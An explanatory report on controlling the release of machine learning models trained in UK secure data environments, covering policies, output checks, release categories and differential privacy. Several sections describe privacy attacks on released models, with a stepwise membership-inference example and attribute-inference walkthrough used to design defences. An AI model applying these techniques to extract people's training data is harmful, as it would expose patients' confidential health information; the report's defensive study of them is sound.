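# Controls on AI models released from secure data environments, and how obligations are enforced after release

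## Secure data environments and what a trained model can carry out of them

A secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment or safe haven, is a computing system where approved people analyse sensitive data and nothing leaves without a check. Many of these environments hold health records, and others hold tax, education or police data. Researchers increasingly want to use them to train machine learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from examples and use them to make predictions about new cases. A model has to leave the environment before doctors in a hospital can use it, and it can carry information about the people in its training data.

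The practice is most developed in the United Kingdom. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) lists the SAIL Databank in Wales, a network of accredited safe havens in Scotland, the Honest Broker Service in Northern Ireland and twelve regional environments that NHS England has funded. DARE UK, a publicly funded programme that works to coordinate this infrastructure, surveyed it in 2025. Of the 63 organisations that replied, 48 identified themselves as secure data environments (*UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025*, 2026).

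Users come from universities, companies and government. A researcher typically logs in from an ordinary laptop and works on the records remotely. The operator is the organisation that runs the environment and checks what leaves it. It replaces names with codes, blocks internet access and prevents copying and pasting out of the system. The data controller, such as an NHS trust that holds hospital records, decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for them. A data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An operator that is separate from the controller is usually a processor.

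Operators organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework by Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England:

- Safe people: researchers have training and authorisation, and sign terms that forbid them to re-identify anyone.
- Safe projects: the data owners approve each project, which must serve the public benefit.
- Safe settings: the data stay on a system that prevents unauthorised use.
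- Safe data: researchers see only de-identified records, and only the ones their question requires.
- Safe outputs: staff screen everything that a researcher asks to take out.

Trained models put most strain on the last of these, the output check.

### The output check on an ordinary table

*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who has data on the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. Suppose she wants to publish a table of how many people in each age band took a certain drug and went into hospital with heart problems. She asks the operator to export the file, and a staff member opens it.

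Baragilly and colleagues describe how staff check release requests in five steps at PIONEER, a Birmingham environment for acute-care records. Staff first decide whether policy permits the request. They confirm that the file's type matches its extension, and judge whether that type of file could have other data embedded in it. Then they read the contents, and a senior colleague signs off the release.

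Checking a table mostly means looking for small numbers. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, imagine a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Anyone who knew her could recognise her and learn the cause of her death. Operators therefore set a minimum count for each cell. Of the 22 participants interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues, seven required at least five people, two required ten, and eight varied the limit with the study and the data. If a cell falls short, the researcher can merge two age bands and resubmit the table.

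Some outputs need less scrutiny than a table. Operators treat linear regression coefficients as safe because each one summarises everyone in the data and in practice reveals no single record. A trained model can appear similarly safe because it also consists largely of estimated numbers.

### Why a trained model defeats the check

Those numbers are the model's weights. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the examples, and the finished weights then determine every prediction the model makes. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or more coefficients, whereas a machine learning model may have millions of parameters, usually stored in a binary file that no person can read. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that only a computer can assess such an output.

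The comparison with regression also fails because the two kinds of model have different purposes. A statistician wants to know whether tall people are better at basketball than short people, and prefers a few coefficients that a reader can interpret. Someone building a machine learning model wants to predict how good a particular person is likely to be, and will use as many parameters as an accurate prediction needs. With that many parameters, a model can overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of individual people in the training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) places trained models anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much individual detail they retain.

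Some types of model contain records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by finding the stored cases that most resemble the new one, so releasing the model means releasing those cases too. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived and patients who died. It keeps the training records that determine the boundary because it needs them to make predictions.

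DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a Green Paper from the GRAIMATTER project, presents such a case as a scenario, using a public, anonymised data set. Researchers train a support vector machine to predict which hospital patients will survive, and ask to export it. The operator's staff find that the file contains exact copies of 441 of the 798 patients' records. The researchers cannot remove these records, so they must either build a different kind of model or keep this one on a secure server that answers queries.

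PIONEER met the same problem in live work, and Baragilly and colleagues recreated it with synthetic data. A researcher asked to export a file of performance results that also contained a support vector machine, stored in a dictionary within a list. The model held rows of patient data. The rows were standardised, but the same export request included the averages needed to convert them back. The model took up only a few kilobytes, so its size did not suggest that it held patient data, and the software issued no warning. Staff found the rows because they knew how support vector machines work and opened the file layer by layer.

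The risk of releasing training data depends on how results are saved as well as on the type of model. In another PIONEER case, the researcher wanted only performance figures but saved them with a common Python tool that writes objects from memory to disk, and the file also contained the training data.

### What an attacker can learn from a released model

A model that stores no rows of its training data can still reveal information through its behaviour. How much an attacker can do depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, such as submitting an X-ray and receiving the probability of a tumour. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can see its weights.

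Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* that white-box access generally carries more risk than black-box access, and that black-box attacks take more effort. Hiding the weights is only a partial defence, because the best-established attacks of the kind described next use only the model's outputs. Brännvall and colleagues note that attacks can succeed even when the model returns a label without a probability.

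**Membership inference** means working out from a model whether a given person's record was in its training data. It exploits the fact that models are often more confident about cases from their training data than about new ones. DARE UK's Green Paper illustrates it with a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to a certain drug. The researchers release the model and describe their method in a journal. They do not know that their data include a Member of Parliament who lives near the hospital, and whose age, weight, smoking and other illnesses are public knowledge. The attack then runs as follows:

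1. The attacker invents a set of fictional patients and trains an imitation of the published model on them.
2. The attacker compares the imitation's confidence on patients from its training set with its confidence on other patients, and trains a second model to tell the two groups apart.
3. The attacker enters the politician's details into the real model and feeds the resulting confidence to the second model, which puts the chance that he was in the study at 92%.

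In an example with a fictional politician and synthetic data, an attacker infers that the politician's record was used to train a model. Everyone in the study had cancer, so the attacker has probably learned the politician's diagnosis. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) ranks revealing membership in the training data as a weaker disclosure than revealing a person's identity or a confidential fact about them, except when everyone in the data shares a sensitive condition. This is often true of disease registers and drug trials.

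A positive result is also less conclusive than it looks. Let A be the share of the attacker's candidates who really were in the training data, T the share of those members that the attack flags, and F the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged person was a member is then

P = (A × T) / (A × T + (1 − A) × F).

If an attack flags 80% of the people who were in the training data and 20% of those who were not, the reliability of a flag depends on who is being tested. When one candidate in a hundred was in the data, only about 4% of flags are correct. When the attacker has already narrowed the candidates down so that half of them were in the data, 80% are correct. Using such an attack on a whole population would therefore produce mostly false positives, but someone who already had reason to suspect that a particular local patient was in the data could learn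 a good deal. Average performance can also understate the risk, since an attack that performs poorly overall may still be right about a few unusual people.

**Attribute inference** means using a model to fill in unknown facts about a person when other details are already known. It counts as a leak only if the attacker learns more than the general pattern in the data would reveal. In the Green Paper's example, a model trained on 200 patients predicts the risk of cancer. The attacker knows that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but does not know his weight category or blood pressure. The attacker tries all 20 combinations of the four weight categories and five blood pressure categories. The politician's true combination produces a confidence of 93.8%, while the next highest is 57.7%. A much larger training set would have made this harder, because many patients would have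 shared his characteristics.

**Model inversion** uses a trained model to reconstruct whole records that were probably in its training data. Some writers, including Jefferson and colleagues, also use the term for attribute inference. The attacker starts with a rough guess at the data and repeatedly refines it, looking for data that could have produced the model. The result is usually approximate, and operators have no agreed limit on how close a reconstruction can be to the original. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the clinicians who treated an unusual tumour might recognise its scan even from an imperfect copy.

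### Three sources of risk

The Green Paper sorts the dangers by who causes them. A careless researcher may save patients' records in the model file, or overfit the model and so make it easier to attack. A researcher may also smuggle data out by deliberately hiding it in a model. Finally, an outsider may obtain a model after release and attack it.

The evidence is strongest for careless researchers, because PIONEER's staff have caught such cases. Deliberate smuggling is so far a theoretical worry, as Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence of it in secure data environments. They still take it more seriously for models than for tables, because a large unreadable file has far more room to hide data and because a complete medical image or genome may be worth stealing. Smuggling would also be hard to spot, and nine of the 22 participants interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues said this made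 algorithms and software very challenging to check.

Both kinds of researcher act before the model leaves the secure environment, so a good enough output check could stop them. Only the outsider's attack happens entirely after release, when the training data's remaining protections are how the researchers built the model and any restrictions that still bind the people who hold it.

### How ready the environments are

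Jefferson and colleagues report early interviews with 14 UK and six international secure data environments, none of which had mature processes for checking models. The full study by Kavianpour and colleagues gives slightly different totals, with 22 participants and 19 providers, 16 of them in the UK. Five participants allowed the export of AI models, eight prohibited it and five were prepared to consider it.

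Practice has since changed, and whether a model can be released depends on the environment where it was trained. The University of Dundee's environment now reviews each model's risks and documentation, carries out a separate technical assessment, and may still refuse to release the model, according to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, describe a framework for judging a model's risk before release, which they developed in workshops with researchers, data owners and the public. UK LLC, an environment that links long-running population studies, lets no AI model in or out under its May 2026 policy.

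DARE UK's Green Paper stated in 2022 that a literature search had found no example of a data breach from a trained model, and attributed this to the newness of the field, particularly in health. The cases that Baragilly and colleagues have documented since are near misses, in which staff removed the patients' data before anything left the environment. This record offers only modest reassurance. Researchers have extracted training examples from GPT-2, a public language model, so the danger extends beyond constructed scenarios, and an operator could not detect an attack on a copy of a model held on a private computer.

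## Release to the public, to another environment and to an outside party

The harm a trained model can do depends partly on who obtains it. DARE UK's Green Paper gives the example of a model that researchers build to help drug users at high risk of insolvency. An employment agency obtains the model and uses it to work out whether a job applicant was in the training data. Everyone in the study used drugs, so the agency concludes that the applicant does too and turns them down. The agency could not have done this if the model had gone only to a second secure data environment where the agency had no account.

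A model can leave the environment where researchers trained it in three ways:

- Public release makes the model available to anyone, with no practical way to call it back. Uploading the weights to GitHub, a website for sharing code, is a public release.
- A transfer between environments moves the model from one secure data environment into another that has its own output check. A team might train a model on Welsh records and then test it on Scottish ones.
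- Release to an outside party gives the model, or access to it, to an identified organisation under an agreement. The recipient might be a hospital or a software company.

### The Green Paper's terms

The Green Paper uses "release", or "egress", to mean any export of a trained model so that people can make predictions with it, which covers all three kinds of release. It uses "deploy" to mean setting up a model where it can make predictions efficiently. A hospital, a second secure environment and an anonymous downloader could all deploy the same file, so the term doesn't indicate who holds it.

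"Grant of a license or transfer" means releasing a model to specific researchers under a binding licence. This is close to release to an outside party, but it does not imply a second output check, since the licensed researchers might keep the model on an office computer. "Public release" means making a work public through publication, presentation, broadcast or other means. That definition covers journal articles as well as model weights, and it omits the fact that nobody can recall a model after public release, which matters most for privacy.

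DARE UK recommends that applicants choose these words carefully when they seek approval, because the wording helps to settle who owns and controls the model afterwards. But DARE UK does not specify which word to use for each destination. Its example risk table covers a model that anyone can download, a model embedded in software with or without limits on queries, and a model that answers queries on a secure server. A committee relying on the table would find no column for a model that moves into another secure data environment, though this may be the best-protected option.

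### How the three kinds compare

| | Public release | Transfer between environments | Release to an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can query the model? | Anyone | Approved researchers in the receiving environment | The recipient's staff, and its customers if the agreement allows |
| Are the weights visible? | Yes | Usually, but only to people working inside the receiving environment | Yes if the recipient gets the file; no if it can only send queries |
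| Can anyone observe how people use it? | No | Yes, the receiving operator can | Only if the host keeps logs or the recipient reports its use |
| Can the data controller recall it? | No | Yes, if the receiving operator agrees to delete it and has let no copy out | By switching off a hosted model; otherwise the recipient must delete its copies |
| Is there an identifiable party to hold to account? | The publisher, but usually not the users | The receiving operator and its approved researchers | The organisation that signed the agreement |

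Public release differs most from the other two in how hard it is to recall the model. DARE UK recommends that data controllers be able to stop people using a released model if it proves too risky, but accepts that this may be technically impossible once the model is openly available. Similarly, a controller can require a hospital to seek fresh approval after a set period, but cannot impose that time limit on people who have already downloaded a public file.

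A licence gives a publicly released model limited protection. DARE UK wants licences on all models, including those on GitHub, with terms that forbid attacks on the model and any use beyond the permitted purpose. The publisher would have grounds to act against a downloader who broke those terms, but would first have to discover the breach and identify the downloader.

The risk of release varies most when the recipient is an outside party. If the recipient can only send queries to a hosted model, the host keeps the weights, can log each query and can end access at once. If the recipient gets the model file, the controller depends largely on the recipient's honesty and competence. An approval that names the recipient but not the form of access therefore leaves much of the risk undetermined.

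### Cases that test the definitions

A company might seal a model inside a medical device and install it in hospitals. The hospitals are identifiable and can sign a licence, so this is release to an outside party. The device's software can restrict who queries the model and how often. But each hospital has a copy of the weights, and DARE UK warns that such software is easier to hack than a secure web service, so the company should assume that a determined user could reach them. If the company put the same model in a phone app for the general public, thousands of unknown people would hold copies, and the release would in practice be public.

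A model can also stay inside the secure environment and answer queries from outside. Under the Green Paper's definitions this is not release, because release means export, but someone who queries the model through a web service is still an end user outside the environment. The user's location matters more for privacy than the file's, because membership inference can work from the model's answers alone.

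If the operator gives accounts only to named hospitals, it has released the model to an outside party, even though the hospitals do not receive the model file. A service open to anonymous users is harder to classify. Anyone can query it, as with a public release, but the operator can still switch it off. That is an advantage, though it does not take back answers that an attacker has already collected. An operator would be prudent to test such a model as strictly as one it meant to publish.

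A model may also move between two projects inside a single environment. At Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, HIC Services treats a move from Project A to Project B as an exit followed by an entry, and requires a separate request for each. Although the file never leaves the environment, projects with separate approvals need the same protection from each other as separate environments do. Project B's researchers may have no approval to see the records used to train Project A's model, and the data controller may have approved those records for a different purpose.

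Some owners put weights on a download site behind a form that each user must sign. This is a public release if the site sends the file to anyone who types a name and ticks a box. It is not public if staff confirm who the applicant is and the applicant's employer accepts the terms, because there is then an identifiable party to hold to account.

A signed agreement cannot guarantee that a model file stays with the person who signed. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, requires researchers and their institutions to accept a Material Transfer Agreement. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), someone breached that agreement by taking de-identified participant data off its cloud platform and listing them for sale on a consumer website. UK Biobank could enforce the agreement, but the data had already left the platform. A recipient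 could pass on model weights in the same way.

A recipient may fine-tune a released model, which means continuing its training on new data. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights, so if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own patients' records, the new version is shaped by both those records and the original training data. If the original controller then recalls the model, deleting the first copy may not be enough, because the fine-tuned version could still reveal information about people in the original training data.

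DARE UK would avoid the problem with a licence term that forbids transfer learning, which means using one trained model as the starting point for another. The drawback is that a hospital could not adapt the model to its own patients. If a licence allows fine-tuning, the cautious course is to treat the adapted model as a copy of the original until tests show otherwise. Each time someone passes the adapted model on, they make a new release. A hospital that receives a model privately under an agreement and publishes its fine-tuned version has made a public release.

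### Which environments let models out

British environments differ on whether any trained model may leave. Some forbid it, others decide case by case, and one forbids most methods that would produce such a model.

Genomics England, which gives researchers access to genomes and linked health records, is among the organisations that forbid the export of trained models. Under its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers may bring in a trained model after review, train models inside the environment and take out statistics on how well they perform, but not the models themselves. Genomics England also rejects any project at the outset if it aims to train a model and export it. It is reviewing the policy.

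In December 2025, UK LLC banned all model exports but still let researchers bring in models, including ones trained elsewhere, if it approved their application (UK LLC, 2025). The 21 May 2026 version of the policy also bans imports. UK LLC expects to widen what researchers may bring in as it comes to understand the risks better, but does not say the same about exports.

*Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025), the February 2025 policy of the NHS environment for North East and North Cumbria, lets researchers export only results from structured datasets. It excludes trained AI models and free-text summaries, but the environment's Data Access Committee can approve an exception for a specific output if there is a legal basis for disclosing it. Ball prepared the policy after considering the positions of Genomics England and the SAIL Databank. It is due for review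 by February 2027.

OpenSAFELY is a service for analysing NHS patient records in England. Its *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, bars researchers from running neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and several other techniques, even if they do not intend to release the results. When deciding which methods to permit, OpenSAFELY considers privacy, the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking outputs, and whether patients and GPs support the method.

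OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) excludes the kinds of predictive model that are hardest to check, but still allows linear and logistic regression, which can also make predictions. A researcher can ask for an exception, for example to use a model to match similar patients within a larger study, but must have written approval before starting. Anything released must consist of aggregated data, and two trained staff must review it first.

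NHS England's national environment has no explicit rule on trained models in its export guidance, but its general rules would exclude most of them. NHS England (2026) describes the export service as a way to take out analysis or code. The July 2026 version of NHS England's *Output your results* requires results to be aggregated summaries suitable for publication, with counts under 10 suppressed and larger ones rounded to the nearest five. A file of weights does not fit that description. The permitted file types include no format designed for models, but this is a weak barrier because a researcher could write weights into an ordinary CSV or JSON file, and staff would have to recognise what the numbers were.

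Other environments judge each model separately. At Dundee, HIC Services attacks the model with full access to its weights and bases its decision on the worst result. The procedure that Eastern England SDE (2026) published on 30 March also requires simulated attacks. Researchers explain the model's purpose and how they trained it, and output checkers use the attack results to decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse.

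Vivli, an international platform for sharing clinical trial data, rules out the export of deep learning and generative models but allows several older methods to go forward for review, under requirements issued in March 2025 (Vivli, 2025). The permitted methods include k-nearest neighbours, even though such models store their training cases. A rule based on model type is easy to apply, but whether a model is "traditional" is a poor guide to its privacy risk. A small nearest-neighbour model can expose more than a large, carefully trained neural network, so much depends on the review.

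UK Biobank's written rules give researchers the most freedom. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the models they train on participants' data and may make them available to third parties. They must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can share them with other researchers. Researchers may not pass on a model that could retrieve participants' records or generate equivalent ones. They decide whether a model could do this, whereas in Dundee and Eastern England the operator's staff assess the model.

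A researcher with permission to share a model must still be able to export it from UK Biobank's platform. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows only summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs, to be downloaded, and it is unclear how model weights would qualify. UK Biobank abruptly closed the platform in April 2026, when the sale listing came to light. UK Biobank's *Will the UKB-RAP be different?* describes a reopening in stages, with no downloads at first, a manual output check of limited capacity later in 2026, and an automated check by early 2027.

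### The argument for a blanket ban

No operator has published a full argument for banning exports, but policies, guidance and campaigners' writing supply its parts. Put together, the case is as follows:

1. A trained model can contain personal data.
2. Operators cannot reliably tell which models do.
3. Nobody can control a model or get it back once it has left.
4. Research can benefit the public without any model leaving.
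5. Operators should therefore let no model out.

There is strong evidence that models can contain personal data. Staff have found patient records inside support vector machines, for example. UK LLC gives this risk as the reason for its ban, which it says prevents accidental breaches of participants' data embedded in weights. The ban applies to all types of model and all intended uses, even though models differ greatly in how much data they retain. Such a broad ban is justified only if operators cannot tell which models are safe.

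medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, objects in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) to very large models that embed patient data "in a way no one can check".

Dundee and Eastern England now have procedures designed for models, which weakens this part of the argument but does not refute it. Their tests can show that a model resists the attacks staff tried, but not that it would resist every attack. The tests also need expert staff. An operator that has none is right to doubt its own judgement and has reason to find help before it releases anything, but its lack of expertise does not show that the models are unsafe. DARE UK proposes a shared group of experts who could work across environments.

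After public release, the uses of a model are largely uncontrolled. The output-checking guidance *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes any model that is out in the world this way, but the description does not fit a transfer between environments, because the receiving operator controls who can use the model and checks what they take out. When a model goes to an outside party, control depends on whether the recipient holds the file and whether the controller can enforce the agreement.

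UK Biobank's experience is a reason for caution about relying on agreements, but not everyone who has studied it concludes that sharing should stop. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, discuss data rather than models. They object to unauthorised movement of data beyond approved research, not to sharing or commercial involvement as such. They recommend that oversight continue after a researcher gains access and that institutions be accountable for later use. Applied to models, their argument favours releases where someone remains accountable, which would be hard to achieve in a public release to anonymous users.

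The most contested claim is that research does not require any model to leave the secure environment. medConfidential argues that researchers can carry out all their safety testing inside the environment and then export the knowledge they gain. Its example is RECOVERY, a trial of Covid treatments, which showed that the drug dexamethasone improved outcomes for certain patients. Doctors changed what they prescribed, and other researchers could examine and challenge the finding without a copy of any model.

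A ban can make research harder to reproduce, because scientists outside the environment cannot run the model to check whether it performs as its developers report. An operator can reduce this problem. Genomics England lets performance statistics out, NHS England lets code out, and UK LLC encourages researchers to share code with others inside its environment. Another approved team could then repeat the training on the same records, or try the method on different ones.

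medConfidential's own complaint about a national model shows how much these smaller outputs matter. Researchers trained the model on patient records in NHS England's environment, and the project was then paused. medConfidential says that the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked before the pause, and asks what evidence supported its public claims of success. Checked performance figures would have gone some way towards answering that question without the model leaving.

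A ban does more damage to external validation, the testing of a model on patients from somewhere other than where its training data came from. A model may learn practices specific to particular hospitals, such as how they record a diagnosis, and then perform badly elsewhere. Statistics from the original environment may not reveal this. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers want to take models out for this purpose. Transferring a model to a second secure environment would allow this testing without exposing the model to the public, but UK LLC's current rules prevent researchers from moving models in or out. If every environment adopted these rules, researchers could not transfer models between any of them.

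Clinical use is the hardest case. The RECOVERY finding fits in a sentence, and a doctor can apply it without a computer. But a model for finding tumours has to process each new patient's scan, so the hospital must either receive the model or be allowed to send queries to it inside the environment. Keeping the model inside might satisfy a literal ban on exports, but outsiders could still learn from its answers. An operator that bans exports must therefore decide separately whether to allow outside queries.

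A ban is easiest to justify as a temporary measure against public release. An operator can lift a ban later but cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it may be worth waiting for better tests. This reasoning applies much less to a transfer to a second operator, who can delete the model if someone discovers a weakness.

Current rules rarely distinguish between release to the public, to another secure environment and to an outside party. UK LLC and Genomics England forbid export to any destination. NHS England requires every output to be suitable for publication. That standard makes sense for a table in a journal, but it does not allow for the protection a second secure environment would provide. The exceptions procedure in North East and North Cumbria is more flexible because its committee could refuse to publish a model and still consider sending it to another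 environment for testing.

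## Protection built into the model before it leaves

After a public release, the only technical protection left is the model's own resistance to attack. DARE UK calls this kind of protection "model disclosure control" and designs it for an attacker with unlimited queries to the model. The alternative, "model query control", restricts who can use a model and how often, but fails once an attacker gets an unrestricted copy.

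Researchers can make a model more resistant to attack by choosing safer training settings, and the operator can attack the finished model to see whether it leaks training data. A stricter method, differential privacy, sets a mathematical limit on what any attacker could learn.

### The operator's checks

DARE UK recommends that, before researchers start work, the operator set aside some of the relevant records and never give them to the research team. Staff will later need to compare people whose records trained the model with people whose records did not, and the withheld records ensure that they have the second group. Staff should divide the data by person and not by row, because a patient with six hospital admissions may have six rows, which could otherwise be split between the two groups. However, a team studying a rare disease may need every patient's records. Synthetic records might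 serve for the comparison instead, but DARE UK left that for future research.

When researchers ask to export a model, they hand over the model file, the full training code and their own figures for its performance. They also describe each input and how the code encodes it, which the attack software needs to know. Staff can then work from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. They run the model on the withheld records. If the researchers reported 90% accuracy and the model achieves 70% here, it has probably overfitted.
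2. They compare the size of the model file with the size of the training data. The model should usually be far smaller. A common function in the statistical language R, glm(), stores the training data inside the model by default, and this check would expose it.
3. They check the file type, and accept only open formats that ordinary tools can load and inspect. They refuse any format that lets them run the model but not look inside it.
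4. They read the training code for steps that store data in the model, and confirm that it does what the researchers described. They also check that the code does not add records or alter only some of them, since either could plant hidden behaviour in the model.
5. They attack the model.

The first four checks can identify an unsafe model, but passing them does not show that a model is safe. For example, PIONEER's staff intercepted a support vector machine whose file size did not indicate a problem. However, a large neural network can be bigger than its training data without containing a copy of that data.

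For the attack, staff run both groups of records through the model and collect its confidence score for each answer. They train a second model on half of the scores to tell the groups apart, then test it on the other half. This simulated attacker has the real training records, which no outsider should have. DARE UK calls this scenario the worst case and accepts that it is unrealistic. An outsider would have to train an imitation of the model on other data, and would usually do worse.

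A similar test covers attribute inference. Staff hide one fact about a patient, such as whether she has high blood pressure, and try each possible value. They record how often the true value alone produces the model's highest confidence, for both the training records and the withheld ones. If the attack recovers the fact for 30% of training patients and 20% of the others, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 suggests that the model has retained something about the training patients beyond the general pattern.

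Some models combine the answers of several smaller ones. DARE UK advises testing the parts as well as the whole, because safe parts can combine into an unsafe model, and a model that is safe as a whole can still contain unsafe parts. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to exploit an unsafe part, but anyone who downloads a public model file has that access.

### How a good average can hide exposed patients

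Suppose staff test a model on 1,000 people whose records trained it and 1,000 whose records did not. The model has memorised the records of ten unusual patients. The attack identifies those ten with certainty but does no better than chance on everyone else. It is therefore right about the ten and about half of the other 1,990, or 1,005 people out of 2,000. That is a score of 50.25%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

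Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random person from the training data than to a random outsider. Here it is 0.505, where 0.5 is pure chance and 1 is a perfect attack. Anyone who runs this attack can identify ten patients, even though both figures make the model look safe.

Staff can expose the problem by letting the attack flag very few outsiders by mistake and counting how many training patients it still catches. The share of outsiders flagged by mistake is the false positive rate, and the share of training patients caught is the true positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the attack may wrongly flag one of the 1,000 outsiders. It flags the ten training patients it can identify with certainty, and about one more by luck before it makes that one mistake. It therefore catches about 11 of the 1,000 training patients, a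 true positive rate of about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Those few flags are also unusually reliable. If half of an attacker's candidates were in the training data, about 92% of these flags would be correct, compared with 80% for the seemingly stronger attack that correctly flags 80% of training patients and wrongly flags 20% of outsiders.

Operators already apply this standard to tables, refusing any table that exposes a single patient, however well it protects the rest. DARE UK reports that its own experiments also found vulnerable models that looked safe by AUC. It proposes a further measure, FDIF, which compares the share of training records among those the attack scored highest with the share among those it scored lowest. In its example of 200 records, an attack's AUC of about 0.6 is within the range expected from guessing, but the ten records it scored highest were all in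 the training data and none of the ten it scored lowest were.

### Software that runs the checks

Few operators have staff who could write these attacks. DARE UK judges that a few days' training might be enough for someone with long experience of machine learning, but not for anyone else. *SACRO-ML* (2026), a free software package from four British universities and NHS National Services Scotland, automates much of the work. Its SafeModel component guides researchers while they train a model, and its Attacks component tests the model afterwards.

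SafeModel supplies versions of the usual training functions that also check the researcher's settings against a central file of permitted settings, which the operator keeps. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The sample rules in DARE UK's guidance require at least five training records in each final group, similar to the minimum count for a cell in a table. Researchers can override a rule, but the output checkers will see that they did.

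The software also guards against tampering by saving a copy of the model when training ends and comparing it with the version the researcher later asks to release. In one sample report, someone had trained a model with groups as small as two, then changed the recorded minimum to ten without retraining. The software listed the change and recommended refusing release. When the settings are acceptable, it recommends only that the model go on to the next check.

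SafeModel rejects nearest-neighbour models because they contain their training records. For support vector machines and neural networks, it uses differentially private training.

The Attacks component includes the worst-case test and a more demanding one, the likelihood ratio attack. For each patient, this attack estimates the model's error with and without that patient's record in the training data, then determines which estimate better fits the real model. This accounts for patients who are easy to predict even when their records were not used in training, but it may require training 50 to 100 imitation models.

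The package also has quick structural tests adapted from the rules for tables and regressions. They compare the number of training records with the number of adjustable values in the model, count how many people share each prediction, and check for predictions made with complete certainty.

Eastern England SDE uses the package for its simulated attacks and offers researchers SafeModel during development. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* lists £393,725 of funding for the Eastern England project, which also produced training materials and procedures for checking ordinary outputs.

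### What large-scale attacks have found

The DARE UK guidance team ran 1,066,950 attack experiments on public health data sets, using seven types of model and a wide range of training settings. They split each data set into three equal parts, one to train the target model, one to build the attacker's imitation of it and one for testing, and repeated the split five times. The published results cover only models that made reasonably accurate predictions, because nobody would want to export the others.

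The experiments compared the worst-case attacker with three who had to train an imitation of the model, one using other records from the same data set, one using synthetic records, and one using unrelated breast cancer data. The worst-case attack gave the highest estimate of risk on average. Many models that resisted an imitation attack failed the worst-case one, but hardly any did the reverse. An operator who ran only an imitation attack, which is more realistic, would therefore have missed weaknesses. Even simple models such as decision trees were sometimes vulnerable.

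Settings that were safe on one data set were not reliably safe on another. With some settings, the attack on a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.5 (no better than chance) on one data set and 1.0 (perfect) on another, so an operator cannot approve a model just because a similar one passed before.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, asked whether settings could at least identify the models most likely to fail. They ran the likelihood ratio attack, with 100 imitation models, on decision trees and two methods that combine many trees. They tested about 73,600 combinations of data, method and settings across six data sets.

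The ranking of settings from most to least risky was similar across data sets. Simple rules derived from data on 1,776 intensive-care patients identified the riskiest fifth of settings in the other five data sets with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the method. Calling every setting low-risk would be 80% accurate, so the share of high-risk settings caught is a more useful measure. The rules caught between 78% and 98% of them in each test.

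This result is compatible with the earlier experiments. A deep tree with tiny groups is usually riskier than a shallow one, but how risky it is depends on the patients. Rules about settings can help researchers avoid the risky ones, often with little loss of predictive performance. In one case, excluding the risky settings lowered the best random forest's AUC for its medical prediction by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

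The structural tests were likewise informative only when they flagged a model. Almost all flagged models were also vulnerable to the likelihood ratio attack, but so were many unflagged ones. An operator can therefore use the tests to reject some models with little computation, but still has to run the full attack on the rest.

At a false positive rate of 0.01, only 451 of the 73,600 combinations gave a true positive rate that Preen and Smith could distinguish from guessing, and at 0.001 only 97 did. These counts are low partly because small data sets make such measurements weak, so they may understate the danger. With fewer than 1,000 test records from outside the training data, a false positive rate of 0.001 allows no mistakes. If half the test records come from the training data, someone guessing at random will name four training patients in a row about one time in sixteen, so an attack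 that truly exposed four people would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. FDIF, which looks at the highest and lowest scores, distinguished most of the attacks from guessing.

### A mathematical limit on every attack

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of the finished model. The procedure includes randomness, so the same records could produce many different models. For a neural network, the usual method limits how far any one record can move the weights at each training step and then adds random noise.

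Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them includes a certain person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including one person can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Lower values of both give stronger protection. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of patients. Otherwise, a procedure that published the complete record of one random patient out of 10,000 would meet this standard, with δ = 1/10,000.

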